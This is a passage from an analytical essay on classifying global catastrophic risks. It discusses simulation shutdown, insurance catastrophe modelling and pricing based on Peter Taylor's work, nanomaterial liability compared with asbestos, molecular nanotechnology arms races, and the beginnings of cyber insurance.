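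Scott Alexander's blog post *Don't Fear The Simulators* (Slate Star Codex, 2019) answers a newspaper version of this argument. Alexander argues that anyone able to monitor a whole universe would know about the experiment years in advance and could fake the result. This seems right, and faking it would improve the simulators' research, because simulated physicists would see what real ones see. He takes the risk of overloading the simulators' computer more seriously, but would postpone the question until there are superintelligences to advise on it.

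Turchin and colleagues sort possible simulations by purpose, including scientific research, entertainment and resurrecting the dead, and rank ten ways a simulation might end. Overload ranks first, followed by a planned end soon after the simulated people build an advanced AI, and a power cut in the simulators' world ranks seventh. They conclude that most of the more likely kinds of simulation would end within tens to hundreds of years, but they call their choice of the most likely kind very tentative.

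On Bostrom's figures, their leading cause of shutdown, heavy computation, looks doubtful for now. Their example is the Bitcoin network, which performed about 10^23 operations a second in 2019. Bostrom's planet-sized computer would perform 10^19 times as many, so only something like nested simulations could plausibly strain it.

### A hazard without a class

Schemes that sort hazards by origin have no obvious place for simulation shutdown. Bostrom counts it among the few existential risks that do not arise from our own activities, but allows that our activities might prompt it. The shutdown would be literally man-made if our descendants run the simulation, but not if aliens do. It could also be either deliberate or accidental.

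A simulation shutdown can also look like another hazard. Turchin and colleagues imagine simulators who study how civilizations destroy themselves and let a nuclear war run its course before switching off the simulation. The people inside would die in the war, and any sensible scheme would classify the catastrophe as a nuclear war.

A simulation shutdown would leave no survivors to record the losses or learn from them. There need not be any near misses to study either. Simulators could stop the program for a century and restart it without our noticing. Unlike an asteroid impact, a shutdown has no smaller version that we could recognize.

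Humanity's survival so far is also poor evidence of safety because of an observation selection effect, which arises when an observer could not have seen some of the possible outcomes. Saad describes an urn in which the turquoise balls lie too deep for anyone to reach, so drawing a red ball is no evidence against there being turquoise ones. Similarly, suppose that 1,000 simulations start together and each has a 1% chance of ending in any given year. After 300 years, about 49 are still running, and nobody remains in the other 951 or so. Historians in all the surviving simulations find three centuries without a shutdown, just as they would if shutdown were impossible.

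Philosophers disagree about how much of the evidence this removes. Some think we should favour hypotheses on which more people like us exist. A low rate of shutdown leaves more people alive, so on their view our survival is some evidence that the rate is low. The same difficulty affects estimates of asteroid impacts, but astronomers can check Earth's record against craters on the Moon, and no comparable check exists for simulations.

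Preventing a shutdown is also hard, because without knowing what the simulators want, nobody can say whether a precaution would raise or lower the risk. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Turchin and colleagues quote, advised people who might live in a simulation to be entertaining and to take part in pivotal events. But if the danger is overload, a quieter world with fewer computers might be safer.

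### What a list gains and loses by including it

Listing shutdown has a benefit even if no one can prevent it. Saad observes that even a tiny constant annual risk lowers the expected value of the distant future much more than that of the near future. At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving is about 90% over a century, 37% over 1,000 years and 1 in 22,000 over 10,000 years. Anyone who prioritizes the far future because it could be so long should take such a risk into account. Listing shutdown is also a way to warn against at least one avoidable act, running our own ancestor simulations, if that ever becomes possible.

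However, listing simulation shutdown, which no one can measure or prevent, takes attention from hazards that people can do something about. Lists made for planning often have rules that would exclude it, as the Cambridge taxonomy of threats does. An entry that most readers find absurd may also make them doubt the rest of the list.

Bostrom's appeal to honesty is also difficult to apply evenly. He excluded religious doomsday scenarios as too unlikely, although religious philosophers also have arguments that their opponents have not refuted to everyone's satisfaction. Saad says that analysts should consider religious catastrophes too, unless they think them astronomically unlikely. A list of every hazard supported by an unrefuted argument would be very long, and its compilers would still have to decide which arguments justified an entry.

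There is therefore a good case for including simulation shutdown in a researcher's catalogue of ways the world might end, provided the compiler does not rank it, since any rank implies a comparison that nobody can make. Emergency planners and underwriters have no use for the entry and can leave it out without being dishonest.

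## Peter Taylor's insurance table of catastrophes

Insurers sort catastrophes by the claims they would cause, and they count even quite small events as catastrophes if enough policyholders claim at once. *Catastrophes and insurance* (Taylor, 2008), a chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's essay collection, explains how they do this. Peter Taylor belonged to both the insurance market Lloyd's and the Future of Humanity Institute.

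The two fields use the word "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes. Taylor reports that the American service designating catastrophes for insurers used a threshold of $5 million, and Zhou and colleagues later gave it as $25 million. The institute's figure for a global catastrophe, $10 trillion, is 400,000 times the higher threshold.

### The cells of the table

Taylor's table classifies catastrophes by kind of loss in its rows and by cause in its columns. Physical catastrophes damage property, and liability catastrophes make someone legally responsible for harm to others. Systemic catastrophes start with a failure in society, the economy or technology that causes large losses in many places.

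| | Natural | Intentional | Accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical** | Earthquake, windstorm, volcano, flood, tsunami, wildfire, landslip, space storm, asteroid | Nuclear bomb in war, nuclear terrorism, arson and attacks on property such as 9/11 | Climate change, nuclear accident |
| **Liability** | Pandemic | War (conventional, nano-, bio-, nuclear), terrorism (nano-, bio-, nuclear) | Product liability, pollution, bio-accident, nano-accident, nuclear accident |
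| **Systemic** | – | Social failure such as war or genocide, economic failure such as an energy embargo | Technology failure such as computer network failure, financial dislocation such as the 2000 stock market crash |

The liability row makes most sense as a list of harms to people, since it includes viral disease and a virus cannot be held liable. War appears in all three rows, and a nuclear accident in two. The repetition is deliberate, or at least harmless, because one event can trigger several kinds of policy. After a nuclear accident, the owners of contaminated buildings would claim on their property insurance, while people who fell ill would sue the plant's operator, who would claim on a liability policy.

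All three nanotechnology entries are in the liability row. Taylor does not define "nano-", but the nano-accident shares a cell with asbestos, which suggests he meant a harmful new material rather than a machine that copies itself. A weapon made with nanotechnology would presumably destroy property too, so it is unclear why the physical row omits it.

Computer network failure is Taylor's example of an accidental systemic catastrophe. The intentional systemic cell contains only social and economic failures, so the table has no obvious place for a deliberate computer attack such as NotPetya.

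Taylor's table has no entry for superintelligence, although he knew about the hazard. The chapter's introduction mentions the "largely unrecognized" risks of machine intelligence. Canadian Underwriter's *Complexity of emerging risks outstripping cat models’ capacity to forecast losses* (2008) reports that Taylor also included machine intelligence among 16 possible upheavals in a talk to insurers that year, and that there were few or no precedents for pricing it. A flawed superintelligence could go under product liability or technology failure. Choosing a column is harder, because the disaster would be an accident from the makers' point of view, but the machine would be acting on purpose.

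Taylor describes global catastrophic risks as "extensive, severe, and unprecedented", but the entries in the table vary widely in how much precedent they have and how far they reach. The answers below apply the two questions to some of the entries and are not Taylor's own.

| Entry | Has it happened before? | Could it be global? |
|---|---|---|
| Windstorm, flood, landslip | Many times | No |
| Asteroid | Yes, but not on a global scale in human history | Yes, if large enough |
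| Pandemic | Many times | Yes |
| Nuclear war | Two bombs in 1945, but no war between nuclear powers' full arsenals | Yes |
| Nano-war, nano-terrorism, nano-accident | No, if "nano-" means molecular nanotechnology | Possibly, especially if the machines copied themselves |
| Computer network failure | Yes, on a smaller scale | Only through accumulation |
| Stock market crash | Many times | Only through accumulation |

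Taylor's cells group hazards that differ in how much precedent they have. Conventional war, which has thousands of years of precedent, shares a cell with nano-war, which has none. Landslips and asteroids also share a cell. An underwriter can learn from the table which kind of policy would have to pay, but not whether there is any basis for setting a price.

### How insurers set a price

In the simplest case, an insurer multiplies a rate by a value. The rate is the underwriter's estimate of the yearly chance of a total loss, so a rate of 0.2% means one total loss in 500 years on average. Taylor gives the example of a house in a safe area that would cost £500,000 to rebuild, with contents worth £100,000. The underwriter charges 0.1% for the building and 0.5% for the contents:

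£500,000 × 0.1% + £100,000 × 0.5% = £500 + £500 = £1,000 a year

The rates come mainly from past claims on similar houses in similar places. They are only averages, so the insurer also needs many customers. An insurer with 100 houses and an annual rate of 0.1% should expect an average of one total loss every ten years, and the claim would be ten times what it had charged for such losses that year. With 10,000 houses, it should expect about ten total losses a year, and a year with twenty would be very unusual. This works only if the houses burn down independently of one another.

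Expected claims are usually the largest part of a premium, but the insurer adds commissions, running costs, profit and the cost of the capital it must hold against bad years. It also adds a charge for uncertainty, which Taylor calls subjective. In some kinds of insurance, such as cover against a government confiscating property, this charge can be larger than everything else in the premium.

### Catastrophe models and the exceedance probability curve

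Claims records are too sparse to give rates for severe earthquakes and windstorms, and such events damage thousands of houses at once. Insurers therefore use computer models, mostly from a few specialist companies. Taylor takes the standard description from a 2006 report by British actuaries, which divides a model into five modules:

1. The **event module** is a catalogue of simulated events, each with a location, physical characteristics and a yearly probability.
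2. The **hazard module** gives the strength of each event at each address, such as wind speed or ground shaking. This is a narrower meaning of "hazard" than the usual one.
3. The **inventory module** lists the insured buildings, with their age, construction and use.
4. The **vulnerability module** gives the share of a building's value that an event of that strength would destroy.
5. The **financial module** applies the terms of the policies to find out how much of the damage the insurer must pay for.

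Suppose the catalogue includes a hurricane with a yearly probability of 0.2% that would bring winds of 200 kilometres an hour to a wooden house worth 400,000 dollars. If those winds cause damage equal to 25% of the house's value, the loss is 100,000 dollars. If the owner bears the first 20,000, the insurer pays 80,000. The model repeats this calculation for every house and every event in the catalogue and adds up the losses. This is a detailed version of the formula that multiplies hazard, exposure and vulnerability, with the terms of the insurance contracts applied at the end.

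The result is an exceedance probability curve, which gives the yearly chance of a loss at least as large as any given amount. A real catalogue has thousands of events, but three imaginary storms are enough to show the method:

| Storm | Yearly chance | Insurer's loss | Chance of a storm loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 50 million dollars | 0.2% |
| B | 0.8% | 20 million dollars | 1.0% |
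| C | 4.0% | 5 million dollars | 5.0% |

The last column is a running total of the chances from the top row down, ignoring the very small chance of two storms in one year. The middle row matches Taylor's example, a 1% chance of losing 20 million dollars or more in any one year. Insurers call this a one-in-100-year loss, but the chance of at least one such year in a century is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100).

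Insurers use the curve to decide how much capital to hold. British regulators at the time required enough to survive a one-in-200-year loss, the point on the curve where the probability is 0.5%. Taylor thinks insurers now understand the effects of many natural catastrophes to within an order of magnitude. Previously, they had mostly guessed from their share of the worst past losses.

### Where a missing loss record breaks the method

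Most of the model fails for a hazard such as an escape of self-copying molecular machines. There are no past escapes to base the simulated events on, so the modeller would have to invent both the events and their probabilities. The hazard module requires data on how fast the machines spread, and the vulnerability module requires data on what they do to a building, but nobody has observed either.

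The inventory and financial modules would still work, because they need only a list of property and the wording of the policies. An insurer can therefore calculate the most it could lose to a hazard that has never occurred, which is the cost if everything it insures is destroyed. Underwriters call this figure the aggregate. It helps them decide whether to exclude a hazard from policies, but they can't use it alone to set a price because it doesn't include the hazard's probability.

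Taylor distinguishes process, parameter and model uncertainty, which dice can illustrate. Someone who rolls a fair die does not know which number will come up, and this is process uncertainty. If the die may be loaded, there is also parameter uncertainty, because the chance of each number is unknown. Model uncertainty is deeper, because the numbers may not come from a die at all. Casinos face only process uncertainty, but insurers face all three. Taylor thinks parameter and model uncertainty matter most for new hazards, because little or no evidence favors one model over another.

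Even a very small probability can be estimated if there is enough evidence to support it. Dutch engineers used tide levels recorded since 1880 to set the height of sea dikes, aiming for a level that the sea would exceed only once in 10,000 years. The record is far shorter than that, but extreme values of many natural quantities follow a regular statistical pattern, and the engineers could work out the pattern from more than a century of tides. An estimate of one in 10,000 for an accident with molecular machines would have no such record or pattern to support it.

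Forecasts based on a good record can still be wrong. In the talk that Canadian Underwriter reported, Taylor showed that three leading forecasters had predicted at most 15 named storms for 2005, but there were nearly 30. For 2006 they predicted 13 to 17, but there were nine.

### The rule of one on line

Underwriters of catastrophe reinsurance (insurance for insurers) have a saying that "nothing is less than one on line", where the "line" is the most the reinsurer could have to pay. Taylor explains this to mean that nobody should price the rarest and largest losses as if the yearly chance of total loss were below 1%, whatever the model's estimate.

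Suppose a reinsurer agrees to pay up to 100 million dollars if a certain catastrophe occurs, and its best estimate of the yearly chance is one in 10,000. For simplicity, assume the catastrophe would use up the whole amount.

Expected loss = 100,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 10,000 dollars a year

Minimum premium = 100,000,000 × 1/100 = 1,000,000 dollars a year

The rule makes the price 100 times the expected loss. The 990,000 dollars above the expected loss has to cover expenses, capital and profit, but most of it is a charge for the possibility that the estimate is wrong.

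There is a good argument for such a charge. Zhou and colleagues point out that for very unlikely disasters, the chance of an error in the theory, model or calculation can be far higher than the risk that the analyst is trying to estimate. If *w* is the chance that the estimate is wrong, *p* is the estimate, and *q* is the yearly chance of the catastrophe if the estimate is wrong, the overall chance is

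P = (1 − w) × p + w × q

If *p* is one in 10,000 and *w* and *q* are both 10%, the total is about 1%. A *q* of 10% would be absurd for an old hazard, because something so likely would almost certainly have happened in the past century. That argument does not apply to a technology that does not exist yet.

The Chartered Insurance Institute's *Future risk* (2012) summarizes an essay by Taylor on how Lloyd's nearly collapsed in the 1980s. In Taylor's account, underwriters had relied too much on losses from a recent quiet period, and so believed that contracts covering only the most extreme losses carried little or no danger.

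The rule sets the same minimum price for a chance of one in 1,000 and a chance of one in a million. For hazards without a loss record, anyone who inferred the probability from the premium could therefore be wrong by a factor of thousands. Taylor accepts that in the extreme tail the price mostly reflects uncertainty.

The extra premium also does not address accumulation, in which one event triggers many claims. A reinsurer that sold 1,000 contracts like the one above would collect a billion dollars a year. If a global hazard struck all 1,000 customers at once, the reinsurer would owe 100 billion dollars, and the extra premium would help only if many decades had passed without a claim.

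### Why global catastrophes fail the tests of insurability

Taylor concludes that insurance works best where there is evidence about losses and legal precedent for what a policy covers. A business also needs enough capital to cover its potential losses and a return that reflects the risk to that capital. Taylor judges that global catastrophic risks meet none of these conditions.

This goes too far as a statement about all global catastrophes, because Taylor's own table includes pandemics and large volcanic eruptions, and there is historical evidence about both. The capital test is the one that no truly global catastrophe can pass. In 2005, when Hurricane Katrina made losses unusually high, insurers covered 83 billion dollars of the 230 billion in catastrophe losses. A loss of 10 trillion would be about 120 times what they covered that year. Taylor thinks a major earthquake or windstorm soon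 after the September 2001 attacks would have brought down many reinsurers.

NAMIC, an American association of mutual insurers, gives a more general list of conditions. An insurable risk should involve many separate exposures, losses that are accidental and reasonably predictable, and a short enough period for each year's premiums to pay for that year's losses. The kind of flawed superintelligence people fear would fail most of these conditions, because it would strike everyone at once, its probability is unknown, and no single year's premiums could pay for the losses.

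Baum, in *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives a simpler reason why insurance cannot cover such events when he asks who would collect the benefits. This rules out insurance against human extinction, but a catastrophe that killed ten million people would leave billions of possible claimants, and the difficulty would be finding a solvent insurer to pay them.

Governments sometimes take over risks that insurers refuse. Taylor mentions the American and British schemes for terrorism, a risk that insurers found too uncertain to carry alone. A government can survive a larger loss than a company because it can borrow and tax, but it has no better information about a hazard that has never occurred.

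Taylor still thinks the modelling methods are worth using. Insurers once considered many natural catastrophes impossible to estimate but now have workable curves for them. He hopes that a better understanding of uncertainty will bring similar progress with new hazards. He recommends starting with rough rankings of likelihood and severity and connecting these to numbers later.

He also points to regularities that researchers have found in extreme events. Wildfires in different parts of the world follow an inverse power law, in which fires become steadily less frequent as their size increases. In the law's simplest form, a loss ten times as large is one tenth as likely. If an insurer's losses followed this form and it had a 1% chance of losing 20 million dollars, it would have a 0.01% chance of losing 2 billion.

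This would help only with hazards unprecedented in scale, because a hazard unprecedented in kind has no small events to measure. The pattern can also change when people interfere. Taylor cites evidence that putting out small fires in southern California made large ones more severe.

Dividing a model into modules seems more useful for new hazards than any statistical law. Even without knowing a catastrophe's probability, researchers can assume it has happened and work out who would suffer, how badly, and who would pay.

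### Taylor's proposals of 2012

Taylor later argued that analysts should make an allowance for unknown events, quantify the risk that a model is wrong, and look for risks that the model does not consider, according to a summary of his chapter in *Essentials of Risk Theory* (Roeser, Hillerbrand and colleagues, 2013). *Five Challenges in Outcome Space* (Taylor, 2012), a set of slides for actuaries, gives some idea of how this would work.

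The allowance for unknown events would come from what the slides call "our track record of getting it wrong". Suppose a quarter of an insurer's catastrophe losses over 30 years came from events that its models had left out. For every 75 dollars of modelled losses, there were another 25 dollars of unmodelled ones, so the insurer should add a third to the modelled losses. This puts a price on a catch-all category, which suits an insurer well because it can use its capital to pay for an unexpected loss whatever the cause.

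But a list of past surprises is itself a loss record. An insurer can use it to set a fair allowance for events about as bad as earlier surprises, such as an earthquake on an unknown fault, but not for superintelligence, because the insurer has survived every surprise on the list. In *Why we struggle with our roulette wheel world*, the economist John Kay recalls a Lloyd's underwriter telling him that the market had nothing to fear from a Japanese earthquake, which everyone expected, and that the danger was in "the risks we never imagined". An allowance based on past surprises covers only some of those risks.

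The modelling company RMS has tried to extend the historical record by imagining how past events could have turned out differently. Its *Reimagining History* (2017) presents this as a way to think of catastrophes that the models omit, such as the earthquake and tsunami that struck Japan in 2011. The method should find larger versions and new combinations of familiar events, but it can't be used without past events to alter.

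For model risk, Taylor proposes weighting several models and revising the weights as evidence arrives. In the slides, three models begin with weights of 80%, 10% and 10% and end with 50%, 30% and 20%. Bayes' rule revises each weight in proportion to the probability of the evidence under that model. The evidence must therefore have been 4.8 times as probable under the second model as under the first, and 3.2 times as probable under the third as under the first.

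Now apply the initial weights to a hazard that has never occurred. If the three models give yearly chances of one in 10,000, one in 1,000 and one in 100, the weighted average is

0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00118

or about one in 850. The most pessimistic model contributes 85% of this, although it has only a tenth of the weight. Twenty years without a catastrophe would change the weights only to about 82%, 10% and 8%. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on the first guess at the weights, and in particular on how seriously the analyst takes the most alarming model.

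The models may also share mistakes. Heinrich and Farmer note that there are only three important providers of catastrophe models and that insurers often use just one, so many insurers can be wrong at the same time. If all the models omit a hazard, each in effect gives it a probability of zero, and so does any weighted average of them.

Taylor's slides quote an objection to the whole approach from the statistician David Spiegelhalter and Hauke Riesch. Spiegelhalter and Riesch do not think analysts should generally respond to the limits of a model by adding more modelling, because each addition brings new assumptions that may be wrong. They would prefer someone outside the exercise to judge whether the model is adequate. This objection seems right for hazards without a loss record. The weighted average above contains no more information than a statement that experts disagree by a factor of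 100, though it looks more precise.

Insurers do not seem to have adopted anything like Taylor's weights as standard practice. *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* (Bradley, 2024) reports that prevailing pricing methods still leave out the uncertainty caused by having so little data on extreme events. Any allowance for it probably still depends on the underwriter's judgement and rules of thumb such as one on line.

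## The two hazards called nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the making and use of structures measured in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. Insurers have listed it as a hazard because nanomaterials already on sale, such as very fine powders and tubes, might prove toxic years from now. Existential risk researchers have also listed it, but they mean molecular nanotechnology, which does not exist.

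The two hazards share a name by historical accident. Norio Taniguchi of Tokyo coined "nanotechnology" in 1974 for manufacturing with nanometre precision, according to *Small sizes that matter*, a 2005 report by the German insurer Allianz. Eric Drexler made the word famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, about machines that build things from molecules. Companies and governments then applied it to so many kinds of chemistry and engineering that it has no single definition, as Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder complain in *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* (2008).

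Each group knows about the other's hazard but sets it aside. Allianz expected self-replicating machines to be irrelevant to insurance for the next decade. Phoenix and Treder judge that accidental releases of nanomaterials will not threaten human survival. When Lloyd's published *Nanotechnology* (2007), the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, remarked that it was mainly about nanoparticles, as one would expect.

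### Nanomaterials and asbestos

Chemical reactions happen at surfaces, so a material can behave differently when it is very finely divided. In an example from Lloyd's, a cube one centimetre across has a surface area of 6 square centimetres. The same material cut into cubes one nanometre across has a surface area of 60 million square centimetres, about the size of a football pitch. Manufacturers want this extra reactivity, but it means safety tests on the ordinary material may not apply to the powder. Lloyd's found that some companies were selling carbon nanotubes with safety information that likened them to graphite, although studies had linked inhaled nanotubes to lung damage.

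Nanotubes cause the most concern because some are shaped like asbestos fibres. When someone inhales asbestos, immune cells fail to digest the fibres and die, and the body deposits scar tissue. Over many years the lungs thicken and absorb less oxygen, and some cells may become cancerous. One study that Lloyd's cites found that nanotubes also inflame and scar the lungs.

The harm from asbestos was latent, appearing long after exposure. Taylor recalls that people considered asbestos a wonder material and that its dangers, though recognized early, got no serious attention until the 1970s. He asks whether some new nanomaterial could be causing a modern version of asbestosis. He points out that new drugs have to go through clinical trials, but new materials mostly do not.

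According to Bassi's (2010) presentation to insurers, a 1906 French factory report recorded the deaths of 50 women who worked with asbestos textiles. By 1918 American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers, but the insurance industry still faced claims later. The reinsurer Swiss Re paid its first asbestos claim in 1966. Even for asbestos, the losses are known only roughly. Bassi puts American insurance losses by 2004 at 55 billion dollars, whereas Allianz gives about 135 billion for American insurers and reinsurers.

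Latency is expensive for insurers because many liability policies are "occurrence" policies, which cover harm done during the policy year, however late the claim arrives. A "claims-made" policy covers only claims that arrive during the policy year. Suppose a manufacturer buys an occurrence policy with a limit of 10 million dollars every year for ten years, while its workers breathe in a harmful dust. If they fall ill decades later, a court may decide that the dust harmed them in all ten years, and the insurer could owe 100 million dollars. Under claims-made policies with the same limit, it would owe at most 10 million if all the claims arrived in one year. Because the same thing could happen at every company that used the material, a slow illness can lead to an accumulation of losses.

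Allianz reports that the reinsurers Swiss Re and Gen Re both recommended claims-made policies for this reason, but that Gen Re said most insurers of nanotechnology were still selling occurrence policies. Lloyd's also advised underwriters to consider claims-made policies, and to imagine events such as a spill from a nanoparticle factory or a chronic illness among its workers.

Insurers disagreed about how alarmed to be. A group of their chief risk officers thought nanotubes might pose as big a risk as asbestos, according to *CRO Forum identifies emerging risks*. The environmental group EDF reports that an American insurer, Continental Western Group, declined to cover nanotubes because it considered the risk unknown and unquantifiable. Allianz opposed any blanket exclusion of nanotechnology. It argued that the field included too many different materials and uses, and that this variety protected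 insurers because unrelated products are unlikely to fail together.

Allianz was right about nanotechnology as a whole, but Continental Western had reasonable grounds for its view of nanotubes. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans and found too little evidence to classify the others. Asbestos is therefore a close precedent for some nanotubes but a poor one for the powders in sunscreen.

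On the grid of precedent and reach, nanomaterials have a precedent in asbestos but are not a global hazard. They would harm people who worked with them or used certain products, and could be global only through accumulation. However, the Food Packaging Forum reports that in 2014 the risk consultant Andrew Auty thought it impossible to judge the risk of nanomaterials from precedent or analogy. An insurer can learn from asbestos how such losses would develop, but not how likely they are.

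Regulators have since become stricter, at least in Europe. In 2010 Lloyd's complained that American authorities were behind European ones (Insurance Journal, 2010). Since 2020 the European Union has required manufacturers to supply separate safety data on the nano-sized forms of their chemicals. An EU ban on several nanomaterials in cosmetics, including forms of copper, silver and gold, took effect in 2025.

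Insurers and their lawyers have turned to other hazards. Covington's *Exposures Explained* (2026), a law firm's guide, covers five emerging risks, including AI and the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS, but has no separate entry for nanotechnology. In *SONAR 2025* (2025), Swiss Re warns of harm from plastics and expects the earliest claims to be in liability insurance. According to interest.co.nz's *Plastic pollution could trigger wave of environmental and health litigation*, Swiss Re thinks better methods of tracing harm to its source could rapidly increase such claims. The same methods would help anyone suing over nanomaterials, for whom Allianz expected proving causation to be a major legal obstacle.

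Nanomaterials have not led to a wave of claims on the scale of asbestos, but it is too early to find this reassuring. The first warnings about nanotubes date from around the early 2000s, so if claims took as long to follow as they did for asbestos, the first would come in the 2060s.

### Self-replicating machines

Molecular nanotechnology would use tiny machines to make complicated things, unlike ordinary nanotechnology, which uses large machines to make small, simple ones. Phoenix and Treder describe a "nanofactory", a desktop device weighing about a kilogram that would turn simple chemicals into finished products and could build a copy of itself in hours. They guess that doubling the number of nanofactories, along with their power supplies and other equipment, might take as little as a few days. If each doubling took three days, one nanofactory would become about a billion (2^30) in 90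 days.

Energy might slow this down. Phoenix's preliminary estimate is that each kilogram of product would require about 200 kilowatt-hours. The last doubling, from half a billion one-kilogram nanofactories to a billion, would therefore use about 107 billion kilowatt-hours in three days, or roughly two fifths of the electricity the world generates in that time. However, Phoenix and Treder think nanofactories could probably build their own solar collectors.

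In 1986 Drexler expected molecular manufacturing to depend on tiny, separate machines that copied themselves. He warned that some might escape and consume the living world to make more copies, a scenario known as "gray goo". Many scientists dismissed it as science fiction. Allianz lists unsolved problems, such as how the machines would get and manage energy and how they would cope with the strong surface forces and constant jostling at that scale. Drexler's best argument is that living cells already contain working machines of this size. Allianz replies that evolution took billions of years to produce them and biologists still do not fully understand even a simple cell. This is a good reason to expect slow progress, but it does not show that such machines are impossible.

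Drexler later played down the danger of an accident. In 2004 he and Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which argued that systems without free-living replicators would be simpler and more efficient. A nanofactory could make another nanofactory, but only if someone gave it power, the right chemicals and a blueprint. To survive in the wild, a machine would also have to find raw materials, convert them into usable chemicals and energy, and carry a computer large enough to hold its complete design. A nanofactory would have almost none of these abilities, so nobody would create a free-living replicator by mistake.

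Someone might still build a destructive replicator on purpose. Phoenix and Treder see no commercial use and no significant military use for such a machine, but they think that irresponsible hobbyists, blackmailers or apocalyptic sects might want it. In 2002, Bostrom had already ranked deliberate misuse well above accidents. Engineers could prevent accidents by making the machines depend on a chemical that does not exist in nature, or by ensuring that almost any copying error disabled them, but an attacker would leave out these precautions. Bostrom also thought that a destructive replicator would be easier to develop than a defence against it.

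### An arms race in cheap weapons

Phoenix and Treder consider war and dictatorship greater dangers than runaway replicators. A country with nanofactories could design a new weapon, test it within hours and make it in enormous numbers. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that fear of runaway machines had diverted attention from this kind of strategic competition.

The United States and the Soviet Union avoided direct war partly because only they had very large nuclear arsenals, and because building such arsenals was slow, expensive and easy to detect. Phoenix and Treder expect many countries to join a race in molecular nanotechnology, since a small nanofactory would be easy to smuggle and could quickly build larger ones. Countries would also have less reason to avoid war, because nanofactories would reduce trade in goods.

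Bostrom distinguishes between arms race instability, where every side in a nanotechnology arms race has strong reasons to keep building weapons, and crisis instability, where every side has strong reasons to strike first. Phoenix and Treder think a lead of even a few months could be decisive, because production grows exponentially. The leader would then be tempted to disarm everyone else before they caught up. The attempt could end in a global dictatorship if it succeeded, or a devastating war if it failed.

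There are reasons to doubt this argument. Phoenix and Treder cite Gubrud's 1997 argument that no country would get far enough ahead. They also concede that software would probably take most of the work in developing "smart" weapons, and a country could not produce software by copying factories. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not use its lead to disarm the Soviet Union by force. Phoenix and Treder warn that the argument could be dangerous even if it is wrong, because a government that believed it might attack unnecessarily.

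The machines of molecular nanotechnology have no precedent, although the nuclear arms race is a precedent for some of the politics. Either a replicator or a war could harm nearly everyone directly. Nanotechnology therefore belongs in the same cell of the grid as superintelligence.

### Why nanotechnology fell down the lists

Bostrom put nanotechnology first among the "bangs" in 2002. Experts surveyed at Oxford in 2008 rated weapons made with it as likely as superintelligence to cause human extinction this century, but in 2020 Toby Ord discussed it under "other risks".

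Slow technical progress is the most obvious explanation. Phoenix and Treder thought molecular nanotechnology might arrive before 2020 if someone started, around 2010, a programme costing between 100 million and a billion dollars. They considered a delay until 2040 implausible. As of 2026, nobody has built a nanofactory. Chemists have made molecular motors and can fold DNA into precise shapes, but they have no general-purpose machine that builds products from molecules, let alone one that copies itself.

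However, the forecast was conditional on a kind of programme that never followed. Lloyd's quotes a figure of 11.8 billion dollars for worldwide nanotechnology funding in 2006, but very little of that money went to nanofactories. The slow progress is therefore only weak evidence that nanofactories are impossible. It also cannot fully explain why nanotechnology declined on the lists, because superintelligence rose on them even though it did not exist in 2020 either.

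A second explanation is that researchers' attention moved to AI and biology, which had working systems to study and new results every year. This would lower nanotechnology's rank even if its danger had not changed. The timing supports this explanation, because Drexler and Phoenix's reassurance about gray goo came out in 2004, four years before the Oxford survey, yet nanotechnology stayed on the lists. The arms-race argument has also never been decisively refuted.

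Finally, other entries may have absorbed the hazard. Much of what Phoenix and Treder feared was cheaper and better versions of existing things, such as drones, sensors and computers, and people now discuss autonomous weapons and mass surveillance without mentioning nanotechnology. Phoenix and Treder predicted that, after a long delay, other technologies would match many of nanotechnology's strengths. The expected order of events has also changed. They thought that computers built by nanofactories would probably lead to AI, whereas Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI that develops nanotechnology and uses it against people, a catastrophe that a classification would list under AI.

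Slow progress compared with AI probably explains most of the decline, because it gave researchers a reason to shift their attention and gave other technologies time to catch up. Some of the concern was absorbed into other hazards. If slow progress is the main reason, nanotechnology ranks lower mostly because researchers expect it to arrive later, and that expectation could change quickly if AI speeds up research in chemistry and engineering.

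## Computer failure in cyber insurance

Unlike molecular nanotechnology, computers already exist and break down every day. Insurers treat computer failure as a possible catastrophe because a single fault can stop thousands of businesses at once. Corporate executives already ranked computer-based risk first, ahead of terrorism and natural disasters, in a late 2005 Swiss Re survey cited in Taylor's chapter.

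Cyber insurance pays for losses from cyberattacks and accidental computer failures. According to Zhou and colleagues, in the 1970s it covered physical damage to computers. Their 2018 chapter on the subject borrows its framework for catastrophes from research on existential risk. Its latest examples date from 2015, before the NotPetya attack of 2017 and the CrowdStrike outage of 2024.

### Degrees of ignorance

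Zhou and colleagues sort computer losses into measurable risk, unmeasurable uncertainty and ignorance of the possible outcomes, and add that an insurer may not recognize its own ignorance. An insurer can prepare for outcomes it hasn't listed by holding extra capital or limiting what it will pay, but it has no reason to do so if it believes its list is complete.

They suggest three ways to learn more, starting with past losses. Their chapter plots data losses from 2000 to 2005 by the number of records involved. The yearly number of incidents larger than a given size *x* falls roughly as

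N(x) ∝ x^(−0.66)

Incidents at least ten times as large are therefore about 22% as common. Each tenfold size range accounts for 10 × 0.22 = 2.2 times as many lost records as the range below it, so the few largest incidents account for most of the total. If claims were proportional to lost records, an insurer that based its price on the average of ten ordinary years would probably charge too little.

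Another way is to ask how a past attack might have done more damage. In 2012 a program called Shamoon destroyed 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco without any reported interruption to supplies, and Zhou and colleagues infer that a similar attack could interrupt them. When no past event is close enough, they invent one. In one scenario, hackers launch missiles from South Korea just after a cyberattack that the United States has blamed on North Korea. North Korea has also seen a leaked document suggesting that China has abandoned it.

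Inventing a scenario reduces ignorance, since someone has now thought of the outcome, but it doesn't make the outcome's probability measurable. Zhou and colleagues propose judging such scenarios by plausibility instead. Plausibility may be enough for an emergency planner, but an underwriter can't calculate a premium from it.

### Computers on Bostrom's grid

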